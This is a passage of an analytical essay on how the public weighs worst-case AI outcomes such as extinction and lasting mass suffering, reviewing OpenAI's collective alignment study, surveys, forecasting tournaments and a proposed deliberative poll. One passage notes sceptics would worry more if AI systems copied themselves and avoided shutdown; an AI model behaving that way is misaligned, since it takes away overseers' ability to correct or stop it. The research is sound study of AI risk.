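The scores depend on which other statements are in the pool. Suppose 60% of people would choose preventing extinction over preventing dystopia, and 95% would choose either over any minor worry, such as chatbots with annoying voices. With only the two catastrophes in the pool, extinction scores 60 and dystopia 40. If an organiser adds nine minor worries, extinction's score, averaged across all its pairings, rises to 91.5 and dystopia's to 89.5. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 2, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

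A pairwise vote also doesn't measure how much worse one outcome is than another. Imagine two towns where everybody ranks extinction as worst, then dystopia, then mass suffering. People in the first town rate the badness of the three at 100, 99 and 98, while people in the second rate it at 100, 10 and 1. Both towns cast the same votes, so both get scores of 100, 50 and 0. The first town's government could reasonably accept a slightly higher risk of extinction to halve the risk of dystopia, but perhaps the second town's could not.

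The distance between two scores mostly reflects how many people agree on which outcome is worse, rather than how much worse they think it is. Extinction wins 90% of the votes against dystopia if 90% of people think it is slightly worse, but only 60% if 60% think it is a thousand times worse. A score near 50 can also result from a voting cycle, in which each of the three outcomes beats one rival by two to one and loses to the other by the same margin. All three would then score 50, and the public would look indifferent.

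CIP's phrase "want to make sure" also mixes badness with likelihood, so a voter might pass over an AI takeover because it seems unlikely. To find out how much worse people think extinction is, a pollster would have to ask about trade-offs, such as how large a risk of dystopia they would accept to remove a 1% risk of extinction.

In response to the ranking, OpenAI agreed that overreliance needed more thorough testing and pointed to work it was already doing. It said it was committed to research and partnerships in line with CIP's recommendations, but it didn't promise to carry out any particular recommendation.

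### The collective alignment study

After the grants ended, OpenAI set up a Collective Alignment team to build a system for feeding public input into its models. In February 2025, OpenAI was running pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed how models behaved. That August it published a study of more than 1,000 people in 19 countries, with about a third of the participants in the United States.

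OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study in which each participant saw between 5 and 20 prompts on which reasonable people might want different answers. For each prompt, participants ranked four responses from best to worst, explained their choice, and wrote criteria for a good response. They did this without reading the Model Spec. Ranking specific responses solves a problem that Huang and colleagues noticed in Anthropic's experiment, where people could agree on a principle without agreeing on what it requires. But the participants worked alone, without the discussion that some of the grant teams had tried.

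OpenAI then gave the Model Spec to a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, and told it to rank the same four responses by applying the text. People agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% agreement may be less impressive than it sounds. Four responses make six pairs, and if OpenAI counted agreement pair by pair, two random rankings would agree on half of them on average. The rankings A, B, C, D and B, A, C, D would agree on five of the six pairs, or 83%, despite having different top choices. OpenAI also acknowledges that the ranker, GPT-5 Thinking, had learned from data on human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that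 training rather than from the Spec. OpenAI could check this by having the same model rank the responses without the Spec and measuring how far agreement falls.

The team looked for possible changes to the Spec where people and the ranker disagreed most. In one approach, a reasoning model proposed changes and kept those that brought the ranker closer to the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. In one conversation, the researcher noticed that people would want the assistant to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated approach missed this, but one researcher couldn't read comments from a million people.

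OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary by the consultancy OwnYourAI, gives the outcome of three of them, and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) gives the same account.

| What participants favoured | OpenAI's decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Political content for a broad audience, whatever the politician, party or campaign | Adopted | Made an existing rule clearer |
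| More political content tailored to particular people | Refused | Could enable individual targeting on a large scale |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | In line with OpenAI's intentions, but safeguards needed more work |

The adopted change clarified something OpenAI already allowed, while the two changes that would have altered its models' behaviour more were postponed or not adopted. The reasons for those two outcomes are sensible, and three cases can't establish a pattern. Still, the cases suggest that public input has the least effect where the public and the company really differ.

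The refusal also points to a weakness of judging single responses. A participant who sees one letter tailored to one voter may find it harmless, and may be right. The danger comes from sending ten million such letters, and nothing in the prompt suggests that scale. OpenAI concedes that participants judged behaviours in isolation, without weighing trade-offs between principles. This problem is even greater for worst cases. A dictator who wants to stay in power forever might need an AI to do a thousand small tasks, each of which would seem acceptable in a ranking exercise.

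The study was unlikely to influence the rules on catastrophe, because OpenAI says it is less likely to adopt a change to rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the rules that users and developers can't override are mostly prohibitions, including on behaviour that could contribute to catastrophic risks. The public has the least influence over these rules, which matter most for preventing extinction and tyranny.

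OpenAI later turned the participants' criteria into a dataset called CoVal, warning that different prompts, participants or ways of combining the answers would lead to different results. In its March 2026 post, OpenAI describes collective alignment as one of the public feedback mechanisms it is investing in. It also says the Model Spec is written primarily for humans, whereas Anthropic wrote its constitution mainly for Claude. Organisers of a citizens' assembly could therefore use parts of the Spec in a briefing with less rewriting than the constitution would need.

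### Global Dialogues

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) also runs Global Dialogues, a series of international surveys in which people answer questions and vote on one another's ideas. The ninth round, on AI in democratic decisions, had 1,103 participants in 69 countries. CIP doesn't present this round as a representative poll. Participants came from an online recruitment service, and 67% were under 35.

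The findings from this round show how people feel about handing over control to AI, which is relevant to dystopian survival. Only 3.7% most wanted an AI to make community decisions for them, compared with 49.7% who most wanted AI to help them understand the issues while they decided. When asked to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans, 65.8% still said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. The findings don't include a question about extinction, mass suffering or any other catastrophe.

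That last answer suggests that many people object to losing control in itself, not just to the bad decisions that might follow. But 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives, though the question didn't describe an irreversible handover. People might give some control to a system they could switch off and still consider a permanent handover a catastrophe.

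### Who has the final say

In 2023 OpenAI wrote that "no single individual, company, or even country should dictate these decisions". According to its 2026 account, anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Model Spec, and a group drawn from the company's departments approves the final version. OpenAI says many changes have come from public feedback. But it chose the prompts for the 2025 study, interpreted the answers and decided which proposals to accept, so critics can fairly call this market research presented as a democratic process.

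There are good reasons for some limits, however. Elected legislatures set the legal limits, and a survey of 1,000 volunteers has no authority to overturn them. Experts also know things that participants don't. Huang argued in the 2023 conversation that experts know what developers can feasibly test and the public knows what it is worried about, though nobody can say exactly how much weight each should get. OpenAI's Lama Ahmad added that training models directly on public input could have unintended consequences for a great many people, but that acting slowly could make the process somewhat less legitimate.

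The case for a company veto is strongest when the public wants looser rules on something dangerous. Suppose 60% of participants want a chatbot that answers any question about pathogens. The other 40% would bear the risk against their will, and so would billions of people who never took part. The case is weaker if 60% want stricter limits on dangerous capabilities than the company has set, because a company that refuses is protecting its product more than it is protecting bystanders. Stricter rules can also do harm, for instance by blocking vaccine research, but the company should have to show that they would.

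It also matters whether a refusal rests on a fact or a value. OpenAI rejected tailored political content because of the risk of mass targeting. It could have explained this risk to the participants and asked them again. If support had collapsed, OpenAI would not have needed to overrule anyone, and if most people had still wanted the change, it would have known that it was overruling a considered view. OpenAI acknowledges that it never checked its final proposals with the participants.

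A company's veto can also make the answers worse. In the ninth Global Dialogue, 48.7% of participants said that one of the main things stopping them from having a say in community decisions was that their view wouldn't change anything. People who expect a company to ignore them have little reason to think carefully about whether extinction is worse than a permanent dictatorship. CIP recommends tying public input to decisions. A company could do this and keep its veto if it announced in advance which rules are open to change and explained every refusal. OpenAI published the data from its 2025 study, so anyone who distrusts its interpretation can redo the analysis, but only for the questions OpenAI chose to ask.

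## What learning, reflection and discussion do to these judgments

A deliberative poll gives people information, time to think, and others to talk to. Researchers have tested each of these on judgments about extinction, suffering or AI risk, but nobody appears to have tested all three together on a random sample of the public. The results look contradictory. In Schubert and colleagues' survey, a four-sentence reminder about the long-term future roughly doubled the share of people who found extinction uniquely bad. But experts and forecasters who argued about extinction for four months barely influenced one another.

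### Thinking harder

Caviola and colleagues tested the effect of reflection in the last two of their studies on population ethics. They told half of the participants to answer quickly and follow their first gut reaction, and the other half to "think long and hard" and not to follow that reaction blindly, though they might end up agreeing with it. Everyone then compared imaginary civilisations and judged which would be better if only one could exist.

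In Study 3c, one civilisation always had 1,000 people at +100 on a happiness scale from −100 to +100. The other was larger and less happy, for example 100,000 people at +90. People who judge a population by its average happiness (averagism) should prefer the smaller civilisation, while those who judge it by its total happiness (totalism) should prefer the larger one, whose happiness in this example adds up to 9 million instead of 100,000.

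Other participants compared unhappy civilisations. Under averagism, 100,000 people at −90 are better than 1,000 at −100, because each person suffers a little less. Under totalism, the civilisation of 1,000 is better, because the larger one contains 90 times as much suffering in total. The table gives the mean answers of 461 Americans on a scale from 1 (averagist) to 7 (totalist), where 4 means the civilisations are equally good.

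| Larger civilisation | Happy, gut reaction | Happy, reflection | Unhappy, gut reaction | Unhappy, reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 people at ±90 | 4.79 | 5.04 | 4.34 | 4.76 |
| 100,000 people at ±70 | 3.51 | 4.21 | 3.55 | 4.06 |
| 100,000 people at ±50 | 2.71 | 3.28 | 3.12 | 3.19 |
| 1 million people at ±50 | 2.87 | 3.49 | 3.44 | 3.77 |
| 1 billion people at ±50 | 2.91 | 3.55 | 3.80 | 4.22 |

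In every comparison, the people who reflected were closer to totalism. The difference averaged 0.56 points for happy populations and 0.35 for unhappy ones, but the gap between those two averages could easily be due to chance. The overall effect is probably real (p = 0.007) but small, with the instruction to reflect accounting for about 2% of the variation in answers.

The bottom row matters most for s-risks. A billion people at −50 suffer 500,000 times as much in total as 1,000 people at −100, but participants were close to indifferent between them whether or not they reflected. As in Study 3b, they may have prioritized the most intense suffering, though they responded slightly to the number of victims. When the population at −50 grew from 100,000 to a billion, the mean moved by 0.68 points among people who followed their gut and 1.03 points among those who reflected. Reflection may therefore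 make people slightly more sensitive to numbers, although this difference could also be chance.

Caviola and colleagues had predicted the shift towards totals because averages are easier to compare. Seeing that 90 is less than 100 takes no calculation, whereas comparing totals takes two multiplications, and only about a quarter of participants in Study 3b calculated the total suffering correctly. Some of the people who reflected may have shifted only because they worked out the totals. In that case they understood the question better but their values did not change, and a worked example in the briefing materials might have the same effect.

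Every group in the study received an instruction, so it's unclear whether reflection raised the scores or hurrying lowered them. Ordinary survey respondents may already think about as hard as the reflective group did. The warning against gut reactions may also have hinted to participants that those reactions were wrong. Participants earned 45 cents each, so most probably didn't think for long.

About a quarter of the people recruited misunderstood zero on the happiness scale, even though the instructions had explained it. Most of them thought it meant extreme unhappiness. Including them in the analysis didn't change the pattern, but careful reflection doesn't help much when someone has misread the scale.

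Study 3d tested a case where averagism leads to a conclusion that most philosophers reject. One civilisation had 1,000 people at −100. The other had the same 1,000 people plus another 1,000 at −10, −50 or −90. The extra people raise the average but add only suffering.

On average, participants still preferred the civilisation with the extra people after reflecting. When the extra people were at −90, close to the worst suffering imaginable, the mean was 3.30 for gut reactions and 3.65 after reflection. Across all three versions, reflection raised the mean from 2.73 to 3.03 for unhappy populations and from 3.33 to 3.91 for happy ones. Only the rise for happy populations was significant on its own, but the two rises didn't differ significantly, so reflection might work equally well on both kinds of judgment, or less well on judgments about suffering.

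Many participants also contradicted themselves. Caviola and colleagues asked them afterwards, in general terms, whether it is good or bad for new unhappy people to come into existence if they are less unhappy than the current average. Most leaned towards bad, but 35% of those who had compared unhappy civilisations gave a totalist answer here after giving averagist answers to the comparisons. Thinking alone evidently doesn't make everybody notice such a conflict. Another member of a discussion group might notice it and ask why somebody who thinks extra miserable lives are bad prefers the world with more of them.

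Before the comparisons, 67 of the 613 recruits refused to accept that a life below zero is not worth living, and the main analysis left them out. They are some of the most interesting respondents for research on dystopian survival, because a person who thinks even a wretched life is worth living has a reason to prefer a permanent dictatorship to extinction.

The shift towards totals doesn't show whether reflection would make people more worried about extinction or about s-risks. Somebody who starts to count totals has more reason to worry about extinction, which might prevent trillions of happy lives, but also more reason to fear a future with trillions of miserable ones. Which worry grows more will depend on the kind of future the person expects.

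### Giving people reasons

In *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2024) ran five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China on how much priority people give to preventing extinction. Participants thought society should spend far more on prevention, but considered it one important issue among several. The median American estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5%, and people thought the chance would have to be around 30% before prevention became the very highest priority. The 30% is also an American median, according to a later version of the paper, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*.

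The researchers then tried to change people's judgments about the relative importance of extinction with "reason-based interventions", but found them "relatively fixed and hard to change". This gives reason to doubt that briefing materials would transform the public's priorities.

The two medians suggest one explanation. Suppose the priority people give to preventing extinction is proportional to the probability they assign to extinction. At 5%, preventing extinction has a sixth of the priority it would need to come first. An argument that convinced them the chance is 10% would raise this to a third, which is still too little. An argument that extinction is twice as bad as they had thought would have the same effect. People can therefore learn a lot without changing their answer to a question about their top priority.

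This is only a sketch, since the people who answered 5% may not be the people who answered 30%, and few people consciously multiply anything when they set priorities. Some may think that money can do little about extinction but a lot for schools and hospitals, and an argument about how bad extinction would be doesn't address that view. Others may have kept their answers because they didn't take in the arguments.

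Respondents might also need different information from the arguments they usually hear. In a world of eight billion, a 5% chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths, and a 30% chance means 2.4 billion. Respondents may have chosen 30% because it sounds like a serious probability, without working out how many expected deaths they would be tolerating at 20%. Organisers could show them the conversion in a briefing and ask again. Some would probably lower their threshold, while others might reply that a society can't organise itself around expected deaths.

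### An hour with an advocate

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a book talk at Harvard by Nate Soares, who is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spent 13 minutes summarising the case that sufficiently advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised objections, including that language models may be easier to align because they learn from human data. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

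In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares report attendees' estimates of the probability that AI will cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment if companies proceed largely unimpeded. Attendees chose one of seven probability ranges. Among the 89 who answered both before and after the event, the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most (54) chose the same range both times, while 29 moved up and six moved down.

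| Familiarity with the subject | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Before the talk, people's estimates didn't depend on how familiar they were with the subject. Afterwards, newcomers gave higher estimates than people who knew the subject well, so the newcomers weren't just catching up with everyone else. The fall in the experts' estimates comes from only two people and may mean nothing.

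The event shows how persuasive one advocate can be to an audience that wanted to hear the argument. Kestin raised objections, but Soares was the only guest, and nobody was there to argue that the risk is small. A good sceptic might have moved the same newcomers 12 points in the other direction. In a deliberative poll, participants hear experts who disagree, so a change in opinion depends less on which speaker the organisers invited.

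The audience was also self-selected. People who find the idea of AI extinction silly had little reason to attend, so the attendees may have been more open to the argument than the average person. There was no control group, and some attendees may have felt they ought to report more worry after listening to Soares for an hour. Kestin and Soares acknowledge the self-selection, the social pressure and the single speaker, and note that anonymous answers only partly reduce the pressure. They didn't survey the attendees again later, so nobody knows how long the change lasted.

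The newcomers' confidence in their estimates also rose the most, by 0.80 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.30 for everybody. Kestin and Soares think this fits people gaining clarity about a subject. But people also become more confident when they hear a good case for one side and a weaker one for the other. Kestin and Soares could have checked for this by asking the newcomers for the best argument against Soares, which somebody who has learned about a controversy should be able to give.

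The event may also have changed priorities. Before it, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war, and afterwards 96% did. The share who agreed strongly rose more, from 73% to 85%. Most people already agreed strongly before the event, so their answers could not go any higher. In a 2023 YouGov poll that used the same wording, 70% of American voters agreed, so a similar talk would have more room to change the public's answers.

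### Four months of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years. Participants wrote down their forecasts and reasons, then revised them in teams, with prizes for good explanations.

Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, so the organisers also rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say. This gave everyone a reason to understand people they disagreed with.

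| Median forecast for 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |

Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports the forecasts for all causes, and Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports those for AI. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The AI questions counted any fall in the population below 5,000 as extinction, so these forecasts don't distinguish between everyone dying and a few thousand people surviving. The forecasts are also dated, because participants last updated them a month before ChatGPT came out.

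According to the institute, few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say this would be puzzling if participants were carefully weighing evidence. They think participants were more likely looking for evidence that confirmed their views, which is safer when a forecast can't be checked for decades. As support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. These participants also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts.

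The format may be partly to blame. One participant, commenting under the institute's announcement, recalled that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time they had forgotten the details. They also never felt connected to their team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, and suggested teams of three to five. Another participant had wanted to set up calls, and couldn't remember ever having a conversation in a comment thread where both sides learned something and changed their minds. Deliberative polls avoid these problems because people talk live in moderated groups.

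Participants may also have been right not to change their views. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups had done about equally well overall on the 38 short-term questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. This is little evidence of who is right about 2100, but neither group had an obvious reason to defer to the other.

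Experts and superforecasters disagreed about probabilities but had similar priorities. Before and after the tournament, participants divided an extra $10,000 and the time of 100 new researchers among different existential risks. They also divided $50 billion, assuming that nobody was spending anything on these risks yet. Both groups gave AI the largest share each time, except that after the tournament, superforecasters gave nuclear risk the largest share of the $50 billion and AI the second largest.

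Hadshar suggests that superforecasters thought nuclear risk deserved more money overall, but that an extra dollar would do the most good in AI because it was underfunded. An eightfold disagreement about the chance of extinction from AI was therefore compatible with agreement on where to send the next $10,000. The exception is also one of the few visible changes in the tournament, and it is a change in a priority. It could be an accident, because not everybody answered the later survey.

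### Eight weeks with the other side

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31, both much longer than a deliberative poll takes.

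The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said the project's arguments weren't why they had changed their forecasts.

The groups' own views hardly changed, but they summarised each other's arguments well, which is one test of a better-informed view. Their understanding wasn't perfect. A reader pointed out that the sceptics' summary omitted the first item on the concerned group's list, that many things have to go right for humanity to avoid extinction.

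The sceptical and concerned groups had different expectations about AI, including how soon it will far surpass humans and how hard it would be for such an AI to kill everyone. Their disagreements were often connected to more general assumptions about the world. The sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants thought that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction, and they put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. The participants looked for questions whose answers by 2030 would bring their views closer together, but one of the best they found was expected to close only about 5% of the gap.

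A briefing about what AI systems can do may change more minds than another round of debate about what goals they might have. The sceptics said they would take the risk more seriously if AI systems demonstrated dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. In a survey after the 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 1% if AI able to replace human labour arrives by 2070. The same group's median without that condition had been 0.225%.

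The groups disagreed much less about the next thousand years. The concerned participants gave a median chance of 40%, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low self-reported well-being. The sceptics were therefore much less optimistic about AI than their figure of 0.12% suggests, which a poll limited to extinction by 2100 would have missed. This question comes closer to covering dystopian survival than any other in these studies, but it combines several outcomes, so it's impossible to tell how much of the 30% was for a miserable future in which people survive.

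The organisers chose these 22 people because they disagreed strongly, which makes them a poor guide to how the public would respond. Scholars who do research with an intellectual opponent seem somewhat more flexible. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and around 41% gave more complicated answers. Many of those scholars had new experimental results to look at together, but researchers can't run experiments on human extinction.

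### Which judgments move

The studies gave people different things and asked them to judge different things.

| Study | What people got | What they judged | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caviola and colleagues, Studies 3c and 3d | An instruction to reflect | Which population is better | A small shift towards totals |
| Coleman and colleagues | Reasons | How important it is to prevent extinction | Very little |
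| Harvard event | One advocate, objections and questions | Probability, and whether AI risk is a global priority | Both rose, especially probability among newcomers |
| Persuasion tournament | Four months of mostly written debate | Probability | Very little |
| Follow-up with 22 people | Eight weeks of reading, discussion and calls | Probability | Little, with a large gap remaining |

Probabilities may move more easily than priorities. The newcomers at Harvard raised their estimates by 12 points in an hour, while Coleman and colleagues struggled to shift priorities at all. The wording of a question can also have a huge effect on probabilities. A comment under the Forecasting Research Institute announcement says that the public's estimates of extinction risk were six orders of magnitude lower when the question asked for odds instead of percentages. A drop of that size would turn 5% into about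 1 in 20 million. An employee of the institute replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team.

A priority may be steadier than a probability estimate because it depends on more than one belief. Someone can double their estimate of extinction risk and still put health care first, because health care matters as much as before. But the evidence for this pattern is mixed. Support for making AI risk a global priority also became stronger at Harvard, and the forecasters' probabilities hardly changed over months.

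How much people had already thought about the subject seems to matter at least as much. At Harvard, the changes were largest among people with little prior knowledge and smallest among those who knew a great deal. The forecasting projects recruited many people with firm opinions. Most people in a random sample would not have thought much about s-risks or permanent dictatorship, so their estimates would probably change a lot. This makes the balance of the briefing and the choice of experts especially important.

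Lack of familiarity can't explain everything, because Coleman and colleagues' participants were not specialists either. Part of the explanation may be what "priority" means. People can agree that extinction deserves attention alongside pandemics without ranking anything lower, but putting it first means putting something else second. The public already largely agrees with the weaker statement, and a talk can strengthen that agreement without changing whether people put extinction first.

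Judgments about badness may follow a third pattern, changing easily without changing priorities. A reminder in Schubert and colleagues' study easily changed how many people found extinction uniquely bad, but someone who agrees that it is could still fund schools first because they think extinction is unlikely or impossible to prevent. If a deliberative poll found no change in priorities, participants could still have changed their minds about how bad the outcomes are.

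Discussion could also push people in a different direction from solitary reflection. In Study 3d, when the extra people were at +10 or −10, 40% of participants gave the most strongly averagist answer and only 7% gave the most strongly totalist one. A typical discussion group of 13 would contain about five of these strong averagists and one strong totalist. If group members moved towards the more common view, discussion would make them care less about totals, whereas solitary reflection made people care slightly more. But the totalist might ask how adding 1,000 unhappy people could improve a world, and the averagists might not have a good answer.

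## Designing a deliberative poll on worst-case AI outcomes

The design below illustrates how organisers could run a one-weekend online deliberative poll in which about 800 people from one country compare extinction with lasting mass suffering. Other organisers might reasonably choose different numbers.

### Three arms

A computer randomly assigns each person to one of three groups, or arms.

| Arm | Studies the briefing | Watches experts answer questions | Talks in a group of ten |
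|---|---|---|---|
| Survey only | No | No | No |
| Briefing only | Yes | Yes | No |
| Briefing plus discussion | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Everyone answers the same questionnaire before the weekend, right after it, and six months later. Suppose that right after the weekend, 23% of the survey-only arm consider extinction uniquely bad, compared with 31% of the briefing-only arm and 35% of the discussion arm. Information then accounts for 8 points of the 12-point difference between the survey-only and discussion arms, and discussion accounts for the other 4.

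The discussion groups write the questions for the experts, and both briefed arms watch the same live session so that the discussion arm doesn't also get more information. O'Malley, Farrell and Suiter (2012) point out in *Assessing the impact of deliberation and information on opinion change* that deliberation often produces new information, so organisers can't separate the two completely. In their Irish experiment, support for water charges rose from 62% to almost 85% among people who deliberated, and didn't change among people who only received the papers. But the people in the second group had said they couldn't attend, and the researchers had to assume that they had read the papers.

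In *Testing the Benefits of Public Deliberation*, Minozzi, Kennedy and colleagues (2023) avoided both problems in an online experiment on immigration with 402 constituents of two US senators. They randomly assigned people to discuss the issue in a group, work through the same material alone, or receive material that they could skip. The solitary group's screens didn't advance until some time had passed, and the briefing-only arm should use the same kind of delay. Across 41 questions on topics such as knowledge, satisfaction and trust, discussion raised scores by 5.8 percentage points compared with the skippable material, and solitary work raised them by 3.3. On factual knowledge, solitary work raised scores slightly more than discussion did (7 points against 4), though that difference could be chance.

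Random assignment doesn't help much if one arm loses more people than the others. Minozzi and colleagues found that their discussion group differed somewhat from the rest, probably because its members had to turn up at a fixed time. They corrected for this with weights, but weights only work for traits that were measured. A better design would ask everyone to keep the same weekend free, pay everyone the same, and reveal the arms only after people have logged in. Practical support also raises attendance. Sandefur and colleagues paid for travel and accommodation in Tanzania, and 370 of the 401 people they invited to deliberate came.

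### Five model questions

The questionnaire begins by describing two outcomes.

- **Outcome A:** Because of AI, everyone on Earth dies within a year. No humans are ever born again, and no other intelligent beings take our place.
- **Outcome B:** Because of AI, one billion people at any one time live in severe pain for most of each day and cannot escape. The other seven billion live much as people do today. This goes on for 10,000 years, after which humanity dies out.

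Outcome B has an end date because without one, some respondents would imagine a rescue and others would imagine the outcome lasting forever. It leaves out AI systems that might suffer, which would need a separate poll.

1. **Likelihood.** "How likely is it that AI will cause Outcome A by 2100? How likely is it that Outcome B, or something close to it, will have begun by then?" People give percentages, and the screen translates them (5% is 1 in 20) and asks for confirmation.
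2. **Badness of extinction.** "Compare three futures: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people and from which humanity recovers, and a catastrophe that kills everyone. Is the difference in badness greater between the first and second, or between the second and third?"
3. **Extinction or suffering.** "Leave aside how likely they are. Which would be worse, Outcome A or Outcome B?" People can also answer "equally bad" or "I can't or won't compare them".
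4. **Trade-off.** "Your government can remove a 1% chance of Outcome A, but only by creating a new risk of Outcome B. What is the largest chance of Outcome B you would accept?"
5. **Priority.** "Your government has an extra $1 billion to reduce dangers from AI. How much should it spend on preventing Outcome A, on preventing Outcome B, and on other dangers?" People then say whether their main reason was likelihood, badness, or how much good the money would do.

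Unlike in Schubert and colleagues' survey, everyone answers the second question, however they rank the three futures, and the rankings go into the results.

One of the questionnaire's two checks reverses the third question for half of each arm, asking "Which would be less bad?" If 60% call extinction worse in one version and 55% call it less bad in the other, neither figure is reliable enough to be a headline result. Such reversals also happen with much more familiar subjects. According to IGC's *Can deliberative democracy cure Tanzania's resource curse*, a strong majority of Tanzanians said yes when researchers asked directly whether natural gas should make fuel and electricity cheaper. When offered a choice between cheap electricity and selling the gas to pay for other things, a majority preferred to sell.

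The other check gives half of the participants a version of Outcome B with 100 million victims instead of one billion. Suppose Hugo would accept a 10% chance of the smaller disaster to remove a 1% chance of extinction. If he thinks ten times as many victims make a disaster ten times as bad, he should accept only a 1% chance of the larger one. People don't have to think proportionally, but if the typical answer is the same for both numbers, they probably didn't take in the number. Each participant keeps the same version throughout, so a change of wording can't explain a change of answer.

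### How many people

The sample size depends on the smallest change organisers want to detect. This illustration uses a rise from 23% to 35%. The 23% is the share of Schubert and colleagues' British control group who found extinction uniquely bad, excluding people with unexpected rankings. Counting those people as not finding extinction uniquely bad lowers the share to 19%, so organisers should run a pilot to find their own starting point.

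They also have to choose how often they are willing to be wrong. A significance level of 5% means that if the treatment made no difference, about one poll in twenty would report a difference anyway. Power of 80% means that if the rise really is 12 points, the poll will detect it four times out of five. The number of people in each arm is then

*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

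Here *p*₁ is 0.23, *p*₂ is 0.35 and *p̄* is their average, 0.29. The values 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the 5% level and 80% power. The numerator is about 3.215 and the denominator is 0.0144, which gives 224 people, rounded up.

The discussion arm needs more people because members of a group influence one another, so ten people from one group tell researchers less than ten strangers would. The intraclass correlation measures how alike the members of a group are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than people from different groups, and 1 if everyone in a group gives the same answer. The required sample grows by a factor called the design effect:

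design effect = 1 + (group size − 1) × intraclass correlation

With groups of ten and an assumed within-group correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45, so the arm needs 224 × 1.45, or about 325 people. If discussion made group members much more alike and the correlation were 0.15, the arm would need 527.

The total is 773 people, or 778 if all 33 discussion groups are full. Organisers have to invite many more, since filling 325 places takes about 836 invitations at the 39% turnout that Chang and colleagues report for Meta's chatbot forum.

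This sample is large enough to compare the discussion arm with the survey-only arm, but it may be far too small to separate the effect of discussion from that of the briefing. If the briefing alone raises the share to 29% and adding discussion raises it to 35%, detecting the 6-point difference takes 948 people in the briefing-only arm and 1,375 in the discussion arm. Using each person's first answer to predict their last reduces these numbers by roughly a third if the two answers have a correlation of 0.6. An organiser who can't afford the larger sample should say in advance that a small difference between the briefed arms won't count as evidence that discussion has no effect.

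The wording check has the same problem. In the smaller arms, only 112 people get each version, which is enough to detect a gap of about 19 points. Combining all three arms lowers the smallest detectable gap to about 11 points.

### Presenting experts who disagree

The briefing has to tell participants how likely experts think these outcomes are, and in late 2026 experts disagree widely. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives a median estimate of about 5% for an outcome like extinction in its 2023 survey of AI researchers, though one of the four question wordings produced 10%. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the risk of extinction at 10% or more. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes a similar estimate from Anthropic's head of alignment science, and Klainerman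 (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, lists two much higher estimates.

| Forecaster | Chance of extinction | Period and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's head of alignment science | Over 10% | Within a decade |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | No period in the cited statement |
| Marcus Williams of OpenAI, reportedly | 70% | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |

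These figures are estimates for different questions. Someone could agree with the last forecast and still expect humanity to survive, because they expect governments to act. The terms of a forecast are also easily lost. Shendruk quotes the first forecast as covering the next decade, then a few lines later describes it as a chance of destruction by 2030. The briefing should therefore print the event, deadline and conditions next to every number.

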